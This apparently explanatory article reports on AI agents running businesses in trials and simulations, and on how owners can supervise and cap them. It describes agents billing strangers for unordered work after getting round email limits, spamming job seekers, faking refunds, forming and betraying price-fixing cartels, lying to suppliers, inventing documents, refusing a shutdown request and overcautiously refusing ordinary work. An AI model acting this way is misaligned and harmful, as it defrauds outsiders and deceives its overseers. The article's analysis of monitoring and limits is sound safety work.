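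### Seven agents and 2,797 emails

Bottleneck Labs repeated the experiment in August with seven models and published the results on 5 September. Each agent had $300, 72 hours and no product. The one-line prompt the company quotes contains no threat of closure, but it may also be shortened, as the company's quotation of July's prompt was.

The seven agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one of them paid itself. Their businesses attracted 11 genuine visitors.

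The most alarming case was Quinn, an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which billed strangers for work that they had not ordered and it had not done. Quinn set up CodeProbe, a service that checks the quality of published software code, and emailed free reports to the owners of some of that code. When it reached the limit on outgoing email, it paid for a second email service and sent another 113 messages before that service blocked it too. It then turned to Stripe, which emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice, and sent 50 invoices for detailed audits, for between $49 and $599 each and $12,350 in total.

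Quinn considered whether sending an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive. It reasoned that the owners had already received a free report, so billing them for the next one was "a legitimate sales action." Email services limit sending largely to prevent mass mailings of this kind, but Quinn treated the limit in its reasoning as a delivery problem that Stripe could solve.

The invoices averaged $247. If one busy recipient had paid without checking, Quinn would have earned the most of the seven and counted as a success in a ranking by revenue.

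Grok 4.5, under the name G.R. Hawk, offered a résumé-rewriting service called ApplyBoost. It collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Some of the job seekers wrote back to tell it to stop, and one complained publicly that ApplyBoost was emailing about three times a day. When Grok ran out of email allowance, it also turned to Stripe and sent $81 in invoices. Grok's and Quinn's invoices add up to the trial's total of $12,431, so the other five agents sent none.

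GPT-5.6 Sol, again called Saul, behaved better than it had in July. It offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours, but sent 20 messages and got no replies. It then tried to attract attention by posting about its progress and paying for exposure.

Most of the agents also chose to spend most of their time paused. The agent running on a model called Muse paused for more than 40 hours in a row, over half the trial. It makes sense to pause for a while to wait for replies, but an agent with no customers still had plenty of other things to try.

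After recipients complained, Bottleneck Labs stopped Quinn, voided every invoice and shut down the email accounts. It also stopped Grok. The two agents' actions differ legally. American law allows unsolicited business email but requires the sender to stop when asked, while many European countries require consent first. Billing people for work nobody ordered is more serious, because they may think they owe the money.

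Something similar has happened outside experiments. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, describes agents on a platform called iLands that do useless tasks and then email people to beg for money. The people running these agents may have told them to ask, so this is better evidence of how people will use agents than of what a model does without being told to.

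### Refunds and suppliers in Vending-Bench 2

The best-known case of misconduct in a simulation is Claude Opus 4.6, which set a record in Vending-Bench 2 in February 2026.

Claude Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds to save money. According to Inc., it offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article on the model's release, adds that the model told a customer it had processed a refund when it had not. Claude World reports that when the model reviewed its own performance at the end of the simulated year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes because it had saved hundreds of dollars.

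Unpaid refunds can explain only part of Opus 4.6's lead. It finished about $2,540 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the previous record holder, and even $900 in unpaid refunds would be about a third of that gap. Its false claims to suppliers probably saved it more than the refunds did, by lowering what it paid for stock.

### How the Arena works, and why price-fixing pays

In ordinary Vending-Bench 2, an agent has no competitors. Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own bank balance. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest machine.

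An example with two sellers shows the temptation to fix prices. Suppose each buys a drink for $1.50, and 100 customers a day want one. Customers all go to the cheaper machine, or split evenly if the prices match. If the sellers compete, they keep undercutting each other until the price is barely above cost, say $1.55. They could instead agree to charge $2.15.

| Prices | Seller A's daily profit | Seller B's daily profit | Customers pay in total |
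|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.55 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $155 |
| Both charge $2.15 | $32.50 | $32.50 | $215 |
| A charges $2.14, B charges $2.15 | $64.00 | $0 | $214 |

The agreement raises each seller's profit by $30 a day, and customers pay the whole $60. In reality, some customers would stop buying at the higher price. But if a fifth of them did, each seller would still make $26 a day, more than ten times what it makes when they compete.

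The last row shows why such agreements break down. Seller A can gain $31.50 in a day by charging one cent less. If B responds with a price war, A then makes $30 a day less than it would have under the agreement, so after two days of the war it has lost more than it gained. Cheating becomes more attractive near the end of the simulated year, when there is no time for a long price war. It also appeals more to an agent that wants to beat its rivals as well as make money, because an agreement that everyone keeps doesn't change the ranking.

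In the United States, it is a crime for competitors to agree on prices. A shop may match the price next door as long as the two shops have no agreement. The Arena therefore tests for price-fixing, which a real pricing agent could commit by sending a single email.

### What the models did in the Arena

Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs told Inc. that the model also deceived other players and took advantage of one that was desperate.

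Its successor Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other deception. It still agreed to one arrangement after considering whether this was collusion that someone might report, and then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they charged less than agreed. When it refused an offer, it tended to cite the risk of punishment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused on the grounds that integrity mattered more than a short-term gain. Counting refusals hides this difference, which matters because a model that refuses only to avoid punishment may well accept when nobody seems to be checking.

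Claude Fable 5 went further in June 2026. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, covers five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it anyway, as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for goods, so that the competitor would have to accept its prices.

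Because five runs are few, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. This suggests that Fable 5 is more likely to collude, but if the two models were equally likely to, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also wrote to other agents about six times as often, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

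NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 told a rival it would not agree to fix prices, while privately planning to match the rival's prices. A real shop could lawfully do the same. It would become a problem if both sides understood the refusal as a signal, which is hard to establish from the emails alone.

The Arena run of July 2026 closely followed the two-seller example, with nearly the same prices. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50. As Сизов (2026) recounts in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 protested to Sol but chose not to report it, and cut its own price to $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified. Management answered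 every complaint by saying it might or might not act, and it never did.

Opus 5 appeared to learn from this and went on to break 11 agreements, far more than the others, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. But it did not win the Arena. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The $11,182 that Retail Systems presents as the reward for breaking deals is Opus 5's average from running a machine alone, where it had no rivals to make deals with. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) makes the same mistake.

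Fable 5 did not profit from its cartels either, and finished behind both models it had invited to join them. Price-fixing raises everyone's income in the table above, but an agent still has to buy well and keep its machine stocked.

### The prompt, the game or the model

This behavior has three common explanations, and more than one can be true. The models may have been following a prompt to make a profit by any means, they may have believed they were playing a game, or they may be disposed to act this way in real business too.

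The prompts were one-sided. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that Andon Labs told the model to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". In its published system prompt for Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely" on that balance. A human manager given such an order would normally assume that fraud was still forbidden, but the model has to make that assumption without being told.

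A profit-only instruction is not enough to produce misconduct. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel, and GPT-6 Astra never lied to a supplier and still took first place. The instruction may make misconduct more likely, though. GPT-5.6 Sol bought fake users in July, under threat of closure, and behaved more mildly in August, when the quoted prompt contained no threat. These trials are the closest thing to a comparison, but a loose one, because the second also gave the agent three times as long and a different business.

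A specific prohibition may help too. When Andon Labs banned unsolicited sales messages in Make Me a Million-Bench, the agents found their customers through advertising instead.

There is good evidence that some models thought of the simulation as a game. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 also worked out that it was in a simulation. People bluff at poker without being dishonest in the rest of their lives, and a model might make the same distinction between a game and real life.

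But Fable 5 did not draw that distinction consistently. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, although simulated insurers are no more real than simulated customers. If knowing that nobody could be hurt had been enough, Fable 5 should have been willing to commit the fraud too. Andon Labs speculates instead that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect, such as outright fraud, but permits itself conduct that is harder to prove, such as a quiet understanding on prices.

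The invoices are the best evidence against the game explanation. Quinn's bills went through a real payment company to real people. In the reasoning that Bottleneck Labs quotes, Quinn considers email limits and how pushy an invoice would seem, and treats the recipients as actual sales leads. Grok continued its mailings to job seekers who could reply.

Quinn and Grok ran on different models from the ones that organised most of the cartels, so their conduct does not show that Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5 would fix prices in a real market. GPT-5.6 Sol is a more direct link between simulated and real conduct, because in July 2026 it both double-crossed its partners in the simulated Arena and tried to buy fake users for a real app. The offences differ, but in both cases the model tried to raise its numbers dishonestly. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, refused to enter a false birth date in a real-money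 trial, although its predecessor had lied to simulated suppliers.

A model may also behave better in a test than outside one. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 took far fewer shortcuts after being told its task was part of a benchmark. TechRepublic is right that a simulation does not prove how a model would act in a live business, but that uncertainty gives an owner no reason to expect better behavior there.

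The choice of model seems to matter more than the other two factors, since models given the same instructions in the same simulation behaved so differently. The prompt is still the easiest of the three for an owner to change.

### An agent too careful to sell anything

An agent can also go wrong by refusing too much. In Make Me a Million-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra harmed nobody, but an owner would soon replace it because it refused to accept websites' terms of service, turned away paying customers and sold nothing.

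Honesty and caution are separate qualities. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra, was both honest and highly profitable in Vending-Bench 2. GPT-6.2 Astra was held back by its reluctance to take steps that need not have harmed strangers, such as opening an account.

An owner's instructions could give the agent wide discretion over decisions where a mistake would hurt the owner, such as spending $50 on an advertisement that fails. They could give it very little discretion where a mistake would hurt an outsider, such as billing someone or writing to a stranger twice.

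Inactivity also makes an agent's conduct harder to measure. Muse could not have sent anyone an unwanted email during the 40 hours it was inactive, and a score that counts only offences would rank an inactive agent first.

### Whether newer models behave better

Andon Labs has now tested enough models in much the same way to compare them over several months.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Agreements on prices | Dealings with suppliers and customers |
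|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Organised a cartel | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Took part, less often | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Started every cartel in five runs | Lied to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Invented rival offers, ignored complaints |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Rejected the idea about 30 times | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
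| GPT-6 Sol | September | None | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | September | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |

Price-fixing has become rarer, at least among the three September models, but lying to suppliers has not. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged prices that were only about 79% of the real ones. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked for $1.00 without success. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price.

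OpenAI's models have not improved steadily either. Andon Labs had cited GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as proof that a model could score well without misconduct, but GPT-6 Sol became the first GPT model it caught lying to suppliers. The model also kept selling stock it had promised to withdraw.

Developers' own measurements are more encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The test is relevant to Saul, whose task was close to impossible, but it grew out of a security incident and involves no customers or suppliers.

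Anthropic likewise announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, according to TechFeed, news reports described its conduct in the Arena. The two findings are compatible, because a model can deceive rarely across a wide range of situations and still deceive often when it is competing for money and deception is profitable. The Arena results are more useful to someone who wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers.

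A count of lies depends on how a lie is defined. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This is fair to the models but probably misses some lies, because a model that writes down less of its reasoning leaves less evidence of intent. Such a model would look more honest than one that lies just as often but explains its reasoning.

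A good record also applies only to the model that earned it. An owner who switched from GPT-6 Astra to the much cheaper GPT-6 Sol would get a model that lies to suppliers, and could not have predicted this from its score or price.

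## Supervising the agent and limiting what it can spend

An owner cannot predict how honest a model will be, so the limits on an agent have to hold even when the model behaves badly. A card with a fixed balance meets this requirement, but some other limits work only as long as the model follows them. In *A business with nobody at the desk*, Tally describes both kinds in its own $100 business. The prepaid card and the narrow access keys, which let it use only certain services, restrict it whatever it decides. Its emergency stop is a file named STOP, which has no effect unless the agent obeys it.

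### Caps on money

A prepaid card takes almost none of the owner's time and limits the loss to its balance. But a cap that is too low can end a business before anyone learns whether it works. Rescheck Desk, the most promising of the 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench, spent about $112 for each sale. With Tally's $100, it would, on average, have run out of money before its first sale.

Spending on computing needs a cap too. In Bottleneck Labs' August trial, inference cost about $400 per agent, more than the $300 each agent had in the bank, so limiting only the bank account would have left the larger expense uncapped.

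A limit on each payment does not limit total spending. Claudius's shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom started with $1,000, according to Futurism's *King Claudius*. Twelve orders at Claudius's $80 limit would have used $960 of it.

The strictest arrangement gives the agent no direct access to money. Even in phase two of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay, so that it would always have to check with a person before buying. In the AI Village's 2026 fundraiser, donations went straight to Doctors Without Borders.

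A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from emailing strangers, because an email costs almost nothing. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a message from a Claude agent that had a metered budget for its model and 24 hours to turn $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet into $10. Neither the small balance nor the metered budget stopped it from emailing Schneier, a well-known security expert with no connection to the project.

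### Rules and procedures

The agent that wrote to Schneier also had three rules. It could not use its operator's identity, forge documents or get around identity checks, or claim to be human. It seems to have followed these rules, since it disclosed in its email that it was an AI. But the operator had made no rule about contacting strangers.

AI Digest added such a rule to the AI Village after its agents sent unwanted email. Willison reproduces one message, in which Claude Opus 4.5 thanked the programmer Rob Pike at length for his life's work. The message disclosed at the end that he was dealing with an AI system, but this didn't prevent the unwanted email.

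Waiting for approval of such messages slowed the 2026 fundraiser. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that the agents had asked to promote the campaign on several platforms and were still waiting for a reply. By then they had raised $320 from 12 donors. A faster reviewer could have reduced the delay without letting the agents message anyone they liked.

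Unlike a prohibition, a required procedure gives the agent something to do. Claudius, for example, had to do research before each quote. Prices and waiting times then increased, which may have sent some customers elsewhere.

### Approval by a person

Andon Labs' staff were able to stop the email to MIT and the sale of MacBooks for $5 because both needed a person's approval. Requiring approval for everything would take up much of the time an agent is supposed to save. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day at the San Francisco store, most without human input. In one week these included orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreements to sell local art, and changes to the staff schedule. Checking 40 decisions a day at two minutes each would take someone 80 minutes.

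According to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, Andon Labs overrules Luna only if a decision is illegal or unethical, because the company wants to see what the agent can do without steering it. That suits an experiment, but it also let the store lose almost $39,000 by August. An ordinary owner would also want losses to trigger a review. A review after every $10,000 lost would have happened three times by then.

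People who approve decisions can also shape them. Luna recommended dismissing the employee who had been late only after a member of Andon Labs' staff asked pointed questions. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs replayed the case with other models and concluded that the most advanced would have made the same recommendation, while weaker ones would have hesitated. If the replays included the same questions, they also reproduced the staff member's influence, so they are weak evidence of what the models would have done unprompted.

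### Seymour Cash, the manager agent

In phase two of Project Vend, Anthropic tried using an agent instead of people to approve Claudius's decisions. It gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to increase the pressure on it to perform and to limit its discounts and gifts.

Seymour had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or never selling at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel where the two agents discussed strategy. Seymour also announced that it had to approve every financial decision and that no item should sell at a margin below 50%, which means charging at least twice what the item cost.

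Anthropic reports these changes after Seymour arrived:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Halved |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently | More than 100 refused, about eight times as many approved |

Seymour therefore approved at least 800 requests and refused only about one in nine. Refunds and credits seem to have replaced many of the discounts, and they can cost the shop more. Suppose an item costs the shop $5 and sells for $10. The shop gives up $2 of revenue with a 20% discount and all $10 with a full refund. If the customer keeps the item, the shop also loses the $5 it paid.

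Some of those refunds were presumably owed to customers whose orders had gone wrong. Anthropic published only the relative changes in discounts and refunds, not the number of each, so we can't tell whether the shop gained overall. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money in spite of its manager.

The rule on margins also did not hold for every product. The Decoder, describing a chart of Anthropic's sales, reports that the shop lost 50% on each branded hat. The shop may have sold some of the hats before the rule existed.

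The two agents also distracted each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". One of Seymour's messages celebrated nearly 13 hours in which the business had supposedly gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline". Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

### Why procedures helped more than pressure

Andon Labs describes an office deployment in which a chief executive agent supervised Claudius and another operations agent. In months of work, neither tried to overrule or sidestep the chief executive, but the chief executive was too willing to approve requests.

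Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, so the eagerness to please that made Claudius generous to customers probably also made Seymour generous to Claudius. Seymour also got its information about customers largely from what Claudius wrote.

A manager agent can miss many of a worker agent's mistakes if the two share weaknesses. As an invented example, suppose the worker is about to grant 100 bad requests. A manager whose errors are unrelated to the worker's might miss 10 of them, while one that is persuaded by the same stories might miss 80. The second manager could still do well on a general test of judgement, because its errors are confined to cases the worker also gets wrong.

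Using a different model as the manager might reduce the overlap, though models from different companies also learn from similar text and receive similar training to be helpful. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published a comparison.

Another drawback of pressure was that Claudius could reach a target of 100 sales a week most quickly by cutting prices, without knowing what a tungsten cube costs. The procedure for new products supplied that information, which helps to explain why Anthropic found it more useful than the manager. Anthropic based this judgement on watching the shop, and never ran it with the manager alone or the procedures alone. It concluded that this manager was badly calibrated, not that any manager would be useless.

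### Requests for help

An agent that can ask for help doesn't have to guess when it meets something new. Luna writes to Andon Labs, which it calls "the Board", about broken tools, abilities it lacks and uncertain strategy. When the store's checkout tool broke, Luna reported the fault at once. The time this takes depends on how often the agent asks and how quickly somebody answers. Agents can also ask when nobody is going to answer, as GPT-6.2 Astra did 21 times in a trial that allowed no help.

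Making an agent wait for staff can also cause problems. At one of Andon Labs' office machines, customers wanted refunds, which staff handled by hand. When staff had not responded for half an hour, the agent acting as chief executive wrote in its reasoning about an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT AUTHORITY APOCALYPSE CRISIS" and created many meaningless notes and tasks in the same style. Andon Labs found that in extreme cases such language builds up until agents stop using their tools efficiently.

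The delay was trivial, but the agent could not tell whether anyone had seen its message. An easy precaution would be an automatic reply that gives the agent a time by which to expect an answer and something useful to do meanwhile.

### Reading the logs

Andon Labs has published the fullest description of how to monitor agents at work. Its August 2025 safety report covers seven office machines, which ran on six different models and were used by more than 500 people. The machines made over $14,000 in sales, or about $2,000 each.

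Staff could read almost every customer conversation on Slack. They could not keep up with the agents' other output, such as reasoning, tool calls and messages between agents, so they used other models to read it.

Some of these, called oversight agents, worked alongside the shopkeepers and reported obvious misconduct as it happened. To save money, each saw only a short stretch of messages. The stretches overlapped so a revealing exchange would not be cut in half. Staff also periodically exported an agent's history in much larger pieces and had a reasoning model search it for problems that develop slowly.

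To draw out the agents' intentions, Andon Labs sent each one a daily message asking it to reflect on its goals. It also let the agents write notes that it told them nobody else could see, although staff and the oversight system monitored them. This trick may stop working, because Andon Labs has now described it publicly and Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench from the paper about it.

The reviewers mostly found eagerness to please, sometimes to the point of making things up. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed that it had a script for filling an Amazon shopping cart. When Backlund doubted this and asked for details, the agent gave him a name for the script and a list of its inputs. Even when he threatened to shut it down, the agent did not admit that the script didn't exist and only promised to stop using it.

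An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, invented a pricing department with four named employees. When Petersson asked for a machine's latest safety inspection, the same model made one up, with a date, a clean result for fire hazards and a link to a nonexistent file. An owner who passed that document to an insurer or a landlord could be in serious trouble. Another agent set up a board of directors and appointed a customer it trusted as chairman.

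Andon Labs found no agent that refused to be shut down or tried to collect sensitive information about customers. It doesn't say how many incidents there were, so its examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

The oversight agents' main weakness was that they often could not tell whether a statement was true, and reading more messages would not necessarily help. Checking the imaginary script against the scaffold's complete list of the agent's tools would have shown that it did not exist. For the same reason, an owner should check claims about payments against the bank's records and claims about deliveries against the carrier's.

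The log should also record which model made each decision, because an owner who does not know which model made a mistake cannot tell whether replacing it has helped. Accounts disagree about which model Luna was running on when it fired a worker in August. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Stopping the agent

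Before Fortune's June 2026 conference, a staff member asked the purchasing agent Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human. Lichtenberg reports that it refused. Petersson, half joking, wondered whether the agent had an instinct for self-preservation.

A simpler reading is that Vendo was right to refuse, because the person asking was a customer, and an agent that shuts down whenever a customer tells it to would be easy to sabotage. Vendo also turned down a request backed by a forged hotel letter that named senior Fortune staff. But the episode shows why an owner should be able to stop an agent without needing its agreement.

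The owner can instead freeze the card, cancel the access keys and shut down the program that runs the loop. Every channel the agent can use needs closing. Quinn, the agent that billed strangers in August, had moved from one email service to another and then to Stripe, so blocking its first email account would have done little to stop it.

Stopping the agent can also stop the business. Two psychiatrists who visited Andon Market in June found Luna offline. The employee on duty could not sell them anything, by card or in cash, because nobody had authorised the staff to take payments. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, though some went unanswered, and the mugs they finally bought arrived broken. A card reader and a price list behind the counter would have let the employee make the sale.

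Agents also stop by accident. Tally points out that a session that has stopped can't report the failure. A separate timer can solve this by alerting the owner when the agent misses a scheduled check-in.

### Protecting the people who work for an agent

Andon Labs, rather than Luna, employs the staff of its San Francisco store. The staff have guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and the company says no one's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgement alone. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that the workers' jobs do not depend on the shops making a profit. It also reports that the AI managers offered to lend an employee money and nearly broke labour law.

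This arrangement protects employees' pay when the agent has a bad week, because Andon Labs has to pay wages whether or not the store sells anything. A research company with investors can do this more easily than a shopkeeper can. The arrangement does not guarantee anyone's job, as the August dismissal showed.

Workers hired for a single task can have less protection. *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, a post by Andon Labs, describes how the company's office agent, Bengt, found someone online to assemble a gym, gave instructions by phone, followed the work through a camera and paid the worker, but did not disclose that it was an AI. Luna also did not tell applicants that it was an AI. An owner can prevent both omissions by putting the disclosure in the job advertisement's template, where the agent cannot leave it out.

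### Who answers for the agent's decisions

Luna's statement that the store's failure would be its own has no legal force, since an agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can form a contract for the business using it even if no person looked at the terms. Its drafters had much simpler programs in mind, and courts may still have to decide what happens when an agent accepts terms its owner had forbidden. But a supplier who could not have known about the prohibition would have a strong case.

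A business can also be held responsible for what its agent tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website's chatbot had given wrong information about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The amount was small and the decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but the same reasoning would apply to an agent that promises a delivery it cannot make.

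Quinn's invoices are different because the recipients had ordered nothing and so owed nothing. The business whose Stripe account sent the invoices would be responsible for them. It is much less certain whether the company that made the model could share that responsibility.

Courts have more experience with hiring. *From Hire to Fire*, an article from the University of Miami Business Law Review, discusses *Mobley v. Workday*. The plaintiff, a man over forty, had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and been rejected each time. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. The court let the case go ahead as a nationwide collective action without deciding whether Workday did anything wrong. He sued the software company and not the employers, so a supplier of AI tools cannot assume that only its customers will be sued.

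Luna's interviews lasted five to 15 minutes, and it turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience. That is an ordinary reason, but an employer may have to prove that it was the real one, and would need the agent's records of every rejected applicant to do so.

The law on dismissals is still changing. California's "No Robo Bosses" bill would have required human oversight when an employer promotes, demotes, disciplines or dismisses someone (Fortune, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Andon Labs followed the form the bill called for, since people reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out. How much such a review protects a worker depends on whether the reviewer is willing to disagree.

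The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) classifies the dismissal as an AI incident, chiefly because of the store's financial losses. The entry is AI-generated, does not represent the OECD's official view and does not address who is liable. The Next Web observes that the harder case will come when an agent has no company like Andon Labs responsible for it.

### An illustration: permissions for a $1,000 business

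The following example allocation draws on these trials, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes a small online business that sells made-to-order goods or documents. The owner first divides the money.

| Purpose | Amount | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies, advertising and services | $300 on a prepaid card | The agent, up to $80 per purchase |
| Computing | $100 | The agent, until a meter cuts it off |
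| Refunds and disputes | $200 | Payment software, under fixed rules |
| Reserve | $400 | The owner |

The owner then decides what the agent may do alone.

| Action | Permission | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Set prices and discounts | Free, above a minimum that software enforces | Claudius's sales below cost |
| Issue store credit | Not allowed | $50,000 of credit for $1,000 |
| Refund a customer | Automatic within 14 days, never more than the customer paid | Seymour's generosity, and Claude Opus 4.6's unpaid refunds |
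| Write first to a stranger | Owner approves the text and the recipients, on any channel | Quinn's and Grok's mass mailings |
| Send an invoice | Only for an order that the customer placed | Quinn's $12,350 in bills |
| Accept terms of service | Free for listed services that cost under $20 a month and can be cancelled monthly | Astra's refusals, and Mona's three-year contract |
| Open an account that needs a date of birth | Owner does it | Neon's invented birth dates |
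| Hire or dismiss someone | Owner decides | Luna's late employee |

Before the first review, the agent can spend at most $400, including $100 for computing. That $100 would last about 18 hours at the August trial's average rate, so the agent would have to work in short sessions, as Tally does, or use a cheaper model.

Supervision is expensive for a business this small. If the agent sends ten requests a week and each takes five minutes, the owner spends 50 minutes a week on them. At $25 an hour, that time costs about $21 a week, which adds up to more than a fifth of the starting money after ten weeks. The owner can reduce this cost by adding to the list of approved services whenever the same harmless request comes up twice.

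If the agent spends the whole $300 on advertising at the prices Claude Fable 5.2 paid, it can expect about two sales but has roughly a one-in-seven chance of making none. A first failure therefore doesn't justify closing the business or handing over the whole reserve. The owner could release $100 at a time, after checking the payment company's records for how many visitors reached the checkout and how many of them paid.

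## Working out whether the business made money

An agent's bank balance can rise while the business loses money. Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and has $1,100 in the bank a month later, a gain of $100. The balance includes payments for orders the agent has yet to fill, and the goods for them will cost $150. The owner also paid $120 for computing with a personal card and spent four hours, worth $100 at $25 an hour, answering the agent's questions. Subtracting these three costs from the $100 gain and adding back $60 for unsold stock, valued at what it cost, gives a loss of $210.

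Claims about agents' earnings often leave out at least one of these items. The full calculation is:

*Profit = revenue − goods − fees − advertising − rent − wages − setup − inference cost − unpaid human help*

Revenue here means sales to real customers, less refunds. In the August 2026 trial, Bottleneck Labs rightly excluded the $5 that one agent had paid itself. Stock counts as a cost only once customers have bought it, because unsold stock is still worth something if the shop can sell it.

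Owners most easily forget to count the cost of unpaid help. Andon Labs' office machines had each sold about $2,000 of goods without making a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. If the goods cost $1,500, that left $500 for everything else, and 20 hours of staff time at $25 an hour would have used it up.

Staff time spent on research shouldn't be charged to the business. That includes the time Bottleneck Labs' engineers spent building the software that recorded its agents. But the business should bear the cost of the time they spent voiding one agent's invoices, because any owner of that business would have had to do that work.

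### When to spread the cost of setting up

Root & Relay, a small company run by an AI agent, had no revenue after three weeks and had spent about $174 of its $500. Its *How I Manage Money When I Have No Revenue* lists $100 to register the company in Wyoming, $49 for a year of a registered agent (a service that receives a company's legal mail), and about $25 for a year of two web addresses.

The yearly fees cover 52 weeks, so only about $4 of them belongs to the first three. The registration has no end date, but if the business lasts two years, the three-week share is about $3. Counted this way, the company lost $7 in three weeks, not $174. The $174 figure is useful for working out how long the remaining $326 will last, and the $7 figure for judging whether an ordinary week covers its own costs.

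If the company closes after three weeks, the whole $174 is lost because the registration can't be resold. Trials that end by shutting the business down should therefore charge such fees in full. A computer outlasts the trial, so only part of its price should count. Bottleneck Labs gave each of its seven August agents a Mac mini. If each costs $600 and lasts three years, using all seven for three days costs about $12. Charging the full $4,200 would more than double the trial's loss, and readers would learn nothing useful about the agents from it.

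Root & Relay's accounts also leave out the cost of the software that runs the agent, listing it at $0 because the owner, Jake, pays for it himself. Even a $20-a-month subscription would come to $14 over three weeks, twice the company's share of its setup costs.

### Why a $447 loss took only $99.50 from the bank

Bottleneck Labs' two trials had no revenue, no rent and no wages, which makes their accounts easy to follow.

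| | July 2026: one agent, 24 hours | August 2026: seven agents, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | $350.00 | $2,100.00 |
| Ending balance | $250.50 | $1,740.20 |
| Spent on the businesses | $99.50 | $359.80 |
| Inference cost | $347.50 (implied) | About $2,800 |
| Revenue | $0 | $0 |
| Total loss | $447 | About $3,160 |

In August, the agents' computing cost nearly eight times what they spent on the businesses. Without any spending on advertising and services, 89% of the loss would have remained, so a cheaper model would have reduced the loss far more than more careful spending on the businesses could. Their paid advertisements appeared just 76 times. The businesses had 11 genuine visitors in all, each costing about $33 in business spending, or $287 with computing included.

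Bottleneck Labs reported a July loss of $447 in its headline, but Saul's balance fell by only the $99.50 it paid for app testers. The other $347.50 is most likely the cost of inference, which the company also counted as part of the loss in August.

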